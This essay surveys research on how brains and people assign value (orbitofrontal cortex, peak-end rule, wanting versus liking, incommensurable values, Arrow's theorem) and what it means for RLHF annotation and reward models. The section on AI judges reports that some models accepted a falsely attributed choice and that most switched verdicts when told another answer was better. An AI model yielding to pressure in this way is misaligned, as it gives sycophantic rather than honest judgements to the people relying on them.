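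Practice probably matters too. In 2020 Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues silenced the lateral part while rats chose between new pairings of familiar pellets. Silencing made it harder for the rats to settle on a preference at first, but had no such effect on established choices. So a rat that knows a task well may be able to choose without the region. This fits the null results better than the idea that all such choices depend on it.

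Damage to the human vmPFC also has modest effects on simple choices. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, review studies in which patients' preferences become more variable but remain fundamentally transitive. Damage can change what people care about. According to Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, patients choosing between political candidates gave less weight to competence than other people did, but similar weight to attractiveness. The region seems to help people combine complex information into a stable preference, but they can still form preferences without it.

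### Choosing without values

In *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011), Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater, Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown sort theories of choice into three classes. In the first, the brain computes a value for each option and picks the highest. In the second, it computes values that depend on the other options, as in range normalisation. In the third, it compares options directly without giving them values. For example, someone might buy the cheaper of two bikes if their prices are far apart and the lighter one otherwise. Three of the four authors had created decision by sampling, so they had a stake in theories based on comparison, but the classes are useful whichever theory is right.

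In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain may not represent value on a common scale by default. Neurons whose activity rises with value may be encoding something correlated with value. For example, a monkey offered six drops of its favourite juice is likely to be more alert, pay more attention and expect a particular taste for longer. Kuwabara and colleagues compared 12 variables, and four of them accounted for 91% of the neural responses that any of the 12 could explain. But the 12 did not include alertness or attention, so a good fit to value does not rule out that the neurons encode one of those instead.

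Hayden and Niv also argue that an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose a monkey becomes a little more likely to repeat any choice that turns out better than usual. After enough practice, it will reliably take three drops of grape juice over one of apple juice. An economist could then fit an exchange rate to its choices, even though the monkey has learned only a tendency to give a particular response to each pair of offers.

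Other researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex represents the situation an animal is in, including rules and other facts the animal can't see directly. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, compares this "task state" theory with the value theory. Monkeys with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards, which is surprising if the region stores the objects' values. But in one experiment, monkeys with extensive damage kept track of a hidden strategy as well as healthy monkeys did, which is just as surprising if the region represents task states. Some researchers now combine the theories and propose that the region updates the values of different states.

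Padoa-Schioppa replies to the evidence on learning that animals may use different values to choose than to learn. In his experiments, the monkeys have already learned what each signal means. If so, the evidence on learning doesn't count against the value theory, but animals don't use one scale for both choosing and learning.

The stimulation experiments are a stronger answer to Hayden and Niv. If the neurons encoded only alertness, it would be hard to explain why extra firing favours whichever juice has the wider range of values. A theory without values would need another way to predict this effect. But the experiments show only that value signals influence these choices, and an animal might still make other choices by habit or by a simple rule.

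The brain may also have more than one value signal. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that value-related signals appear in many areas, and that they appear earlier in the ventral striatum than in the vmPFC or orbitofrontal cortex in both monkeys and rats. If different systems compute value in different ways, they could rank the same options differently. Stott and Redish ask whether conflicts between these systems cause some of the inconsistencies that behavioural economists have found.

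### From one task to another

The exchange rate between two juices can depend on how they are offered. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, mixed trials that showed monkeys both juices at once with trials that showed one after the other. Across 241 sessions, the exchange rates in the two formats were highly correlated. But when the offers came one at a time, the monkeys favoured the second offer and showed a stronger preference for the juice they already liked better.

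Shi and colleagues found no sign of either bias in the neurons that encode the value of each offer. The bias towards the second offer arose when the monkeys compared the juices, and the bias towards the preferred juice arose later. If this is right, the monkeys valued the juices the same way in both formats but did not always choose the offer they valued more. This supports a common scale, but it also means that an exchange rate fitted to choices can be wrong about the underlying values, and choices are the only data a reward model has.

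In people, the signal changes with the task. Vaidya and Fellows describe experiments in which activity in the vmPFC tracked different qualities of the same foods depending on whether the instructions emphasised taste or health. It also changed when people were asked to pick the option they liked least. In these experiments, the region seems to represent how well an option serves the current goal. An annotator who switches from judging helpfulness to judging safety might therefore place the same AI answer at a different point on the scale.

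Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies choices between dishes on a menu, candidates in an election, careers and marriage partners. Even if he is right, the circuit could use a different scale for each kind of choice. The values would then not be comparable, just as two readings from a kitchen scale can't be compared if someone resets the zero and changes the units between them. Philosophers and psychologists also dispute the separate question of whether people could, even in principle, put a career and a friendship on one scale.

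Most of the experiments above fit values to choices and then look for those values in the brain during the same task. They give good evidence that brains can put unlike goods on a common scale when a task requires it, but they don't show that the scale holds across tasks. To show that, researchers would have to measure someone's exchange rates in one task and use them, without refitting, to predict that person's choices and brain activity in another task with a different question, different alternatives and a different goal. Reward models need a scale that holds well beyond the original comparisons, because developers use their scores to judge answers that no annotator has compared.

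## Several kinds of utility and values that resist comparison

A single number may not capture how much even one person values one thing. She may want something she doesn't enjoy, or remember an experience as better than it was, so its value depends on whether we measure wanting, enjoyment or memory. She may also care about both honesty and kindness without having a common scale on which to compare them.

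### Choice, feeling, memory and forecast

When Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Economists now mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from that person's choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls Bentham's quantity experienced utility and the modern one decision utility. Its example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

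Most experiences last a while, so we need to distinguish several more kinds of utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, and total utility combines the instant utility of every moment in an episode. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have been. Predicted utility is how good or bad the person expects an episode to feel.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin also worked out when it is right to add up the moments. They assume that a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, that improving a moment never makes the whole episode worse, and that replacing part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole. Given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

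$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral moment. Two minutes of steady pain are therefore twice as bad as one. The last condition is demanding, because a long walk in the afternoon feels different after a morning of tennis. Their answer is that the measure of each moment must already include such effects. They apply the theory only where someone has first decided that experience is what matters, which is not true of everything people care about.

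### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people choose the episode that hurts less. In the short trial, 32 male students each held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the long trial first. All 32 then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 (69%) chose the long one. When the researchers ran the experiment again without asking for reports of pain during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

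The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense and final moments, giving little weight to how long it lasted. In the first experiment, 21 participants reported a clear fall in discomfort as the water warmed. On a scale from 0 to 14, their discomfort averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end of the long trial. If discomfort peaked at 8.5 in both trials, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and $(8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45$ for the long one. Seventeen of the 21 chose the long trial, even though, if their discomfort fell steadily, the extra half-minute added about $30 \times 6.45 \approx 194$ units to their total discomfort.

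| Way of comparing the trials | Better trial |
|---|---|
| Adding up discomfort reported moment by moment | Short |
| Remembering which trial caused less discomfort overall | Long |
| Choosing from memory which trial to repeat | Long |
| Choosing between descriptions of such trials side by side | Short |

The last row comes from unpublished experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention, in which the trials were hypothetical. Almost everyone chose the shorter trial when they could see that the longer one was the same trial with more pain added.

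Choosing the long trial in the cold-water experiment was more likely a mistake than a deliberate decision to accept extra pain for a better memory, though such a decision could be reasonable. On average, participants wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and none of their comments pointed to an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with patients' later ratings of the whole procedure, while duration correlated at only 0.03. In a second study, they randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing. The extra minute was only mildly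 uncomfortable. In the full report, published in 2003 with Joel Katz, the average discomfort rating was 4.4 out of 10 for the longer procedure and 4.9 for the normal one. Patients who had the longer procedure were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

In later research, the neglect of duration looks secure, but the special importance of the peak and the end is less certain. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later evaluations. Duration had almost no effect. However, the plain average of every moment predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end average.

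### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated wanting from liking in animals. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. When he and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they reacted to sugar on the tongue as positively as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine go after sweet food more eagerly than other mice without seeming to like it more.

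In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of painfully salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely short of salt for the first time. The rats went straight to the lever, before tasting the salt again. They wanted something that had only ever been unpleasant, so neither experienced nor remembered utility can explain their behaviour. Facial reactions are only an indirect sign of pleasure, but the experiments make it hard to treat an animal's choices as a measure of its enjoyment.

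### What a thumbs-up records

A user who clicks thumbs-up at the end of a conversation with an AI system is judging the conversation from memory. Suppose she rates her irritation each minute from 0 to 10. One conversation lasts 5 minutes, with irritation at 3 throughout. Another lasts 20 minutes, with irritation at 3 until the system solves her problem in the last minute and it falls to 0. Total irritation is 15 in the first and 57 in the second, but the averages of the worst and final ratings are 3 and 1.5. If the peak-end rule applies, she is more likely to approve of the second conversation, even though it irritated her for nearly four times as long. This prediction extrapolates from experiments that used brief episodes in which people mostly sat still and endured something.

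Other feedback reflects other kinds of utility. An annotator who compares two recipes without cooking them has to predict which one people will enjoy. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin cite experiments in which people could not predict how their own liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week. Whether a user comes back the next day probably reflects wanting more than liking. A thumbs-up may express a judgement that the answer was correct rather than any feeling.

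Asking outsiders to judge doesn't necessarily help. The doctors in the colonoscopy study also rated their patients' discomfort, and they neglected the procedure's duration just as the patients did.

### Two job candidates

Each of these quantities might still have a single scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) claim in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no universal scale for comparing options. They treat the difference between wanting and liking as a separate issue.

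They give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has an h-index of 62, meaning 62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7.

1. We can compare two options only in some respect. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Walasek and Brown call that respect a covering value. A is better as a researcher and B is better as a teacher.
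2. No higher value, such as "academic quality", tells us how much teaching is worth how much research. The two values are incommensurable, so 22 points of h-index neither outweigh 3 points of teaching nor fail to.
3. If both values matter, the university can decide by one of them alone or count how many values favour each candidate. Either way, it needs to know only who ranks higher on each value, because it cannot set the size of one advantage against the size of another.

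Trade-offs are still possible within a covering value. Suppose one standard deviation of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and one of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one standard deviation more extraverted than another, but one less conscientious, should then be better at teaching by 0.3 standard deviations. The weights might be reversed for research, so a model with one set of weights works only while one covering value is relevant.

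The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Walasek and Brown admit they can't prove. They argue that it makes puzzling results easier to understand. If a decoy or a new question brings a different covering value to mind, a reversed preference is no more mysterious than wanting fries when hungry and sorbet when thirsty. They predict that context effects will disappear if an experimenter tells people to care mainly about battery life when choosing a phone. That would be a weak test, because most theories predict that a decoy matters less when one attribute decides the choice.

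More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people chose between apartments that varied in rent and distance from the city centre. When participants could answer either "indifferent" or "cannot compare", they chose "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly for pairs they would otherwise have called equal. They may have meant only that the comparison was hard.

Philosophers have a sharper test, the small-improvement argument. Suppose a hiring committee has no preference between candidates A and B. If it considers them equally good, raising A's h-index from 62 to 63 should make it prefer A. If the committee still can't decide, A and B were not equal.

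The same pattern would be a problem for a reward model. If annotators split evenly between answers A and B, and evenly between B and a slightly improved A, the Bradley–Terry model must give all three the same score. It then predicts an even split between the two versions of A, although almost everyone would prefer the improved one. The answers could still have values on a common scale if people make similar errors about similar answers, which would make the two versions of A easy to compare, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for such errors.

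### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Walasek and Brown connect their argument to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Each covering value plays the part of a voter who ranks the options. The person needs a rule that turns these rankings into one overall ranking, which must be complete and transitive. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The rule works whatever order each value puts the options in.
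- If every value ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each value orders those two. (Arrow's name for this was also "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it concerns rankings instead of odds.)
- No single value always decides the overall order, whatever the others favour.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Walasek and Brown illustrate the problem with a ranking of three apartments, where 1 is the best rank.

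| | Rank on size | Rank on rent | Rank on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Apartment 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Apartment 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the person prefers whichever apartment ranks higher on most of her values, apartment 1 beats 2, apartment 2 beats 3 and apartment 3 beats 1. She could avoid such cycles by adding up each apartment's ranks and picking the lowest total, but then a third apartment can change her preference between the other two. In another example, with seven values, the totals are 13, 14 and 15, and apartment 1 wins. If apartment 2 is withdrawn and she ranks the remaining two again, apartment 1 totals 11 and apartment 3 totals 10, so apartment 3 wins.

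The theorem depends on the values having no common unit. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the spacing within each ranking is not enough to avoid its conclusion. A person might know that one apartment is far better located than another and only slightly smaller, but she also needs a way to compare a gap in location with a gap in size. If she has one, the values are no longer incommensurable in the relevant sense.

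She can also escape by always putting one value first, for example by choosing on rent and using size only to break ties. This breaks the fourth condition, but her choices will be consistent. She can also avoid the problem if the values' rankings have enough structure. For example, an odd number of values can't produce a majority cycle if the options lie along a line and each value's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it in either direction.

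People who rely on ranks won't necessarily choose inconsistently, although Walasek and Brown call inconsistency inevitable. Arrow proved that every rule fails for some set of rankings, but a given person may never encounter such a set. With three options and three values, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings, and only 12 of them produce a majority cycle. If all combinations were equally common, someone who chose whichever option ranked higher on more values would choose in a cycle for one in 18 sets of options. The rarity of intransitive choices in experiments is therefore compatible with Walasek and Brown's theory, but those experiments provide little support for it.

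### Values people refuse to trade

Some people say they would never trade certain values for anything. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these protected values and studied them by asking about acts such as destroying natural forests. People who said an act was wrong no matter how great its benefits also tended to say it was equally wrong no matter how much damage it did. They were often angry at the idea of a trade, and some denied that any values would conflict.

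An absolute refusal to risk a loss breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose someone prefers £100 to nothing, and nothing to the loss of a forest. Continuity requires her to accept a gamble between winning £100 and losing the forest if the chance of losing it is small enough. If she rejects the gamble however small that chance is, no finite utility for losing the forest is low enough to represent her preferences.

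In 2000 Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when others consider such trades. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the first decision a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one. The difference suggests that people may refuse to compare two values to show what kind of person they are, even if they are able to compare them.

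Many refusals also weaken when people are questioned. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up an absolute position after trying to think of counterexamples, and that many accepted a violation if it was unlikely or small enough. But some refusals persist, as Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found in 2007 when they asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among those who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced both.

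A utility function could describe this reaction by treating "taking money for sacred land" as a bad outcome in itself. The value of the money would then depend on what someone was offering it for, so the function would no longer compare money and land on the same scale in every exchange.

### The reply that people choose anyway

Baron thinks trade-offs are difficult in practice but possible in principle. He describes a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. Treating it would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, so she seems able to weigh the two dangers. Walasek and Brown reply that she would make the same choice by following a rule that involves no weighing, such as dealing with the greatest danger first.

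Researchers could settle this by asking about a series of cases instead of one easy one, with miscarriage risks of 1%, 10% and 50% and infections of different severity. If the risk she will accept rises steadily with the danger of the infection, she is trading one against the other. If she ignores all risks below some fixed level, she is probably using a rule of thumb.

A common scale also requires stable exchange rates between the things being compared. In 2009 Ivo Vlaev and colleagues let people pay to avoid electric shocks. People traded money for relief without hesitation, but the price they paid depended strongly on how much money they had been given for that decision. The sums were too small to make anyone noticeably richer, so a difference in wealth wouldn't justify the change in price.

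Economists can reply that a utility function only has to describe choices, not a scale in people's heads. That is correct, and the Dutch adults who divided their budgets fairly consistently show that such a description can work well. But it works only as far as choices are consistent, so it doesn't help when the exchange rate between values changes.

Reward models also have to predict judgements that nobody has made yet, and a description of past choices may not contain enough information for this. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that a utility function can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she wants the vaccine because it helps her avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and its absence 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth $0.15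 \times 10 = 1.5$. If she became immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her, but a model that had learned only the value of each outcome, and not the link between them, would still score it at 1.5.

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic than Walasek and Brown. He argues that most of our values serve more basic ones, so an AI system that understood these links could predict what people want in situations they have never faced. We can guess, for example, that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Understanding these links could greatly reduce the number of values a system has to learn separately. But Walasek and Brown's objection would still apply to the basic values, which de Font-Reaulx's formula adds together on one scale from the start.

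## What is known about the people who label data for reward models

Annotators mostly compare pieces of text, and few researchers have tested whether effects found with gambles, snacks and apartments also appear when people compare text. The direct evidence comes from a handful of recent studies, some of them small.

### Swapping annotators' choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated Johansson and Hall's choice blindness experiment with AI answers instead of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preference labels from Anthropic. After each of ten choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

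Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. They had to rely on memory because the page did not show the two answers side by side.

Wu treats this as evidence that RLHF labels are unreliable. But the participants had already chosen when they saw the swapped answers. In ordinary annotation, that first choice is the label, and a later swap wouldn't change it. As with the faces, the first choice may not have been arbitrary.

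What people wrote gives some support to this reading.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

More than a third of the explanations described the answer the participant had actually picked, although it was no longer on the screen, which means those participants remembered something about their preference. Nine people never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have stayed silent out of politeness or a wish to finish.

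Developers who collect only labels face an indirect risk. Wu cites a 2014 experiment in which researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps carried over into their later choices. If the same happened with AI answers, one false record could change later labels, but Wu did not test this.

Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and two people each independently miss it with probability $e$. They will agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so agreement of 56.1% implies that $e$ is about 33%. However, two people with firm but different tastes would also disagree, so the figure doesn't show that either would change her own answer. Wu cites Michael Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples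 for systematic reasons rather than by chance.

### AI judges

Developers can also use AI judges instead of annotators. Wu gave 15 models a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the mistake at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

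This was easier than the human test because the model's first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the mistake almost every time.

Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched 91% of the time. This result suggests that a judge's labels could change if its instructions reveal which answer someone prefers, although in routine labelling nobody argues with a judge after its verdict.

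The order of the answers also affects the verdict. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. Newer AI judges may be more consistent.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu measured how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher score (accuracy) and the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers (the reward margin).

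In a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved with about 33% reversed. Accuracy changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If annotators prefer A to B with probability $p$, and someone reverses a fraction $s$ of the labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes

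$$p' = (1-s)p + s(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If $s$ is 0.19, $p'$ is about 0.75 and the gap halves to 1.1. With enough data, A still gets the higher score as long as the errors are random and $s$ is below one half.

Checking only accuracy would miss this because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores. When the gaps shrink, the penalty for drifting from the starting model counts for more relative to the reward. Lowering the penalty would fix this only if all gaps shrank by the same proportion, and the gaps for clear preferences shrink the most. With 19% of labels reversed, the gap for a 99–1 preference falls from 4.6 to 1.4, while the gap for a 60–40 preference falls from 0.41 to 0.25.

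To test whether this affected an AI system's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks lower as the share of reversed labels rose. When half the labels are reversed, they contain no information about which answer is better, so those picks were no better than random.

Even so, every faulty model's highest score rose when it had more answers to choose from. This would happen with any scoring rule, since adding answers can't lower the highest score. Rising reward scores are therefore weak evidence that a system is improving.

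Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because a label on two nearly equal answers should give little information about their scores. Wu suggests that real errors cluster on such pairs, but the evidence for this comes from the AI judges, so both claims need further testing.

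Wu chose the error rates of 16% and 33%, so the experiments don't show how close real datasets are to them. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, either. But large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

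### Asking the same person again

One way to check whether labels are stable is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and similar questions in two datasets of human ratings. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes.** The annotator has no view but answers because the task requires it. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
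- **Constructed preferences.** The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The rating reflects confusion, inattention or a badly designed task. One person gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question.
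- **Genuine preferences.** The annotator has a view that lasts over time, survives rewording and predicts what she does.

The political scientist Philip Converse identified non-attitudes in 1964, when he found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys.

Ghafouri and colleagues match each of their consistency checks to a type of failure. Different answers to an identical question suggest a non-attitude, and different answers to equivalent wordings suggest a constructed preference. Sensitivity to order suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts. None of the checks can detect that annotators understand "helpful" differently if each annotator applies their own meaning consistently.

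Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, in which someone rated an identical answer from the same model twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

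These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But in just over half of those 136 pairs, the prompts or answers were not identical, so some of the differences may have been reasonable.

The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement and can't distinguish a non-attitude from a careless click. The researchers called a response a non-attitude partly because they could think of no plausible reason to have a view on it, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that group.

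In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording.

| Subject of the prompts | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
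| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor prompts show a clear effect of wording on the average. For the app prompts, many people gave very different ratings across wordings, but the averages were almost equal, which is what random variation would produce. Nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how much ratings would have varied without rewording.

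One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that decision is open to question. For example, the first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which could sound less like sabotage. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people with two reworded pairs and found a significant shift in one of them.

Exact repeats would give a clearer answer at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 job of 10,000 annotations would add $250. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats so that annotators don't answer from memory.

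### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens to harm labels when inconsistent annotators are left out. They grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size}}.$$

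The more consistent annotators, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether someone answers the same question the same way each time. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about animal cruelty, ranging from mild to severe, and five harmless prompts. Ann rates the cruelty prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Ben rates all five 100. Both rate the harmless prompts 0. Ann's ratio for cruelty is 0.69 and Ben's is 0, so Ben counts as more consistent, even though only Ann distinguishes mild cruelty from severe. Ben also gives higher ratings on average. The link between consistency and strictness could therefore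 come partly from how the researchers defined consistency.

Splitting annotators at the median also removes half of them, however reliable they are.

The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. It appears to come from simulations with five randomly chosen annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 17 changes are 11.3% of the 150 prompts, but the changes from both halves add up to 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two.

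Panels of five annotators give unstable results. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will have a majority that disagrees 41% of the time. The Decoder's article *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten raters per example.

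A filter might also remove particular points of view. *PluriHarms* reports that traits such as education and experience of toxic content help explain why annotators disagree about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict their ratio, so their filter probably doesn't exclude one demographic group. But it excludes more of the lenient annotators, and leniency can be a stable view rather than a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering on exact repeats would be safer, because Ann would pass as easily as Ben.

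### Ratings and pairwise choices

Annotators' ratings can conflict with their choices, just as the prices people put on gambles can conflict with their choices between them. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported in 2023 that preferences inferred from separate ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both people and AI judges. People tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when comparing two answers. Tied ratings and ordinary disagreement between annotators may explain part of the 60%, but the difference in what people favoured fits the idea that they weigh qualities differently when rating than when comparing.

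### Changing how annotators choose

Developers could also train annotators, or change the question, so that their choices better fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People learned that a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, then compared pairs of short paths.

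RLHF methods for tasks with several steps usually assume that people prefer the path that has earned more points so far (its partial return). People might instead prefer the path with less regret (fewer points lost compared with the best possible play).

Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. Path A goes three moves straight towards the goal. It has scored −3 so far and can still finish with 45. Path B goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. It has scored −1 so far, but the goal is now eight moves away, so it can finish with at most 41. B is better by 2 points on partial return, but A is better by 4 on regret. With a logistic choice rule, people would choose B 88% of the time under the partial return model and 2% under the regret model, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret their choices.

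Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other.

| Change | Intended model | People who got the change | Did choices move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return | Partial return | 39 | Yes |
| Display each path's regret | Regret | 43 | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate partial return | Partial return | 10 | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate regret | Regret | 10 | Yes |
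| Teach partial return, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes |
| Teach regret, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No clear change |
| Ask which path has better immediate outcomes | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly |
| Ask which path reflects better decision-making | Regret | 9 | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers worked, but it requires already knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. Training people is more practical, though it didn't always help. People who learned to use partial return followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices in the original game performed poorly. The researchers suspect that regret didn't carry over to the new game because calculating it was tiring.

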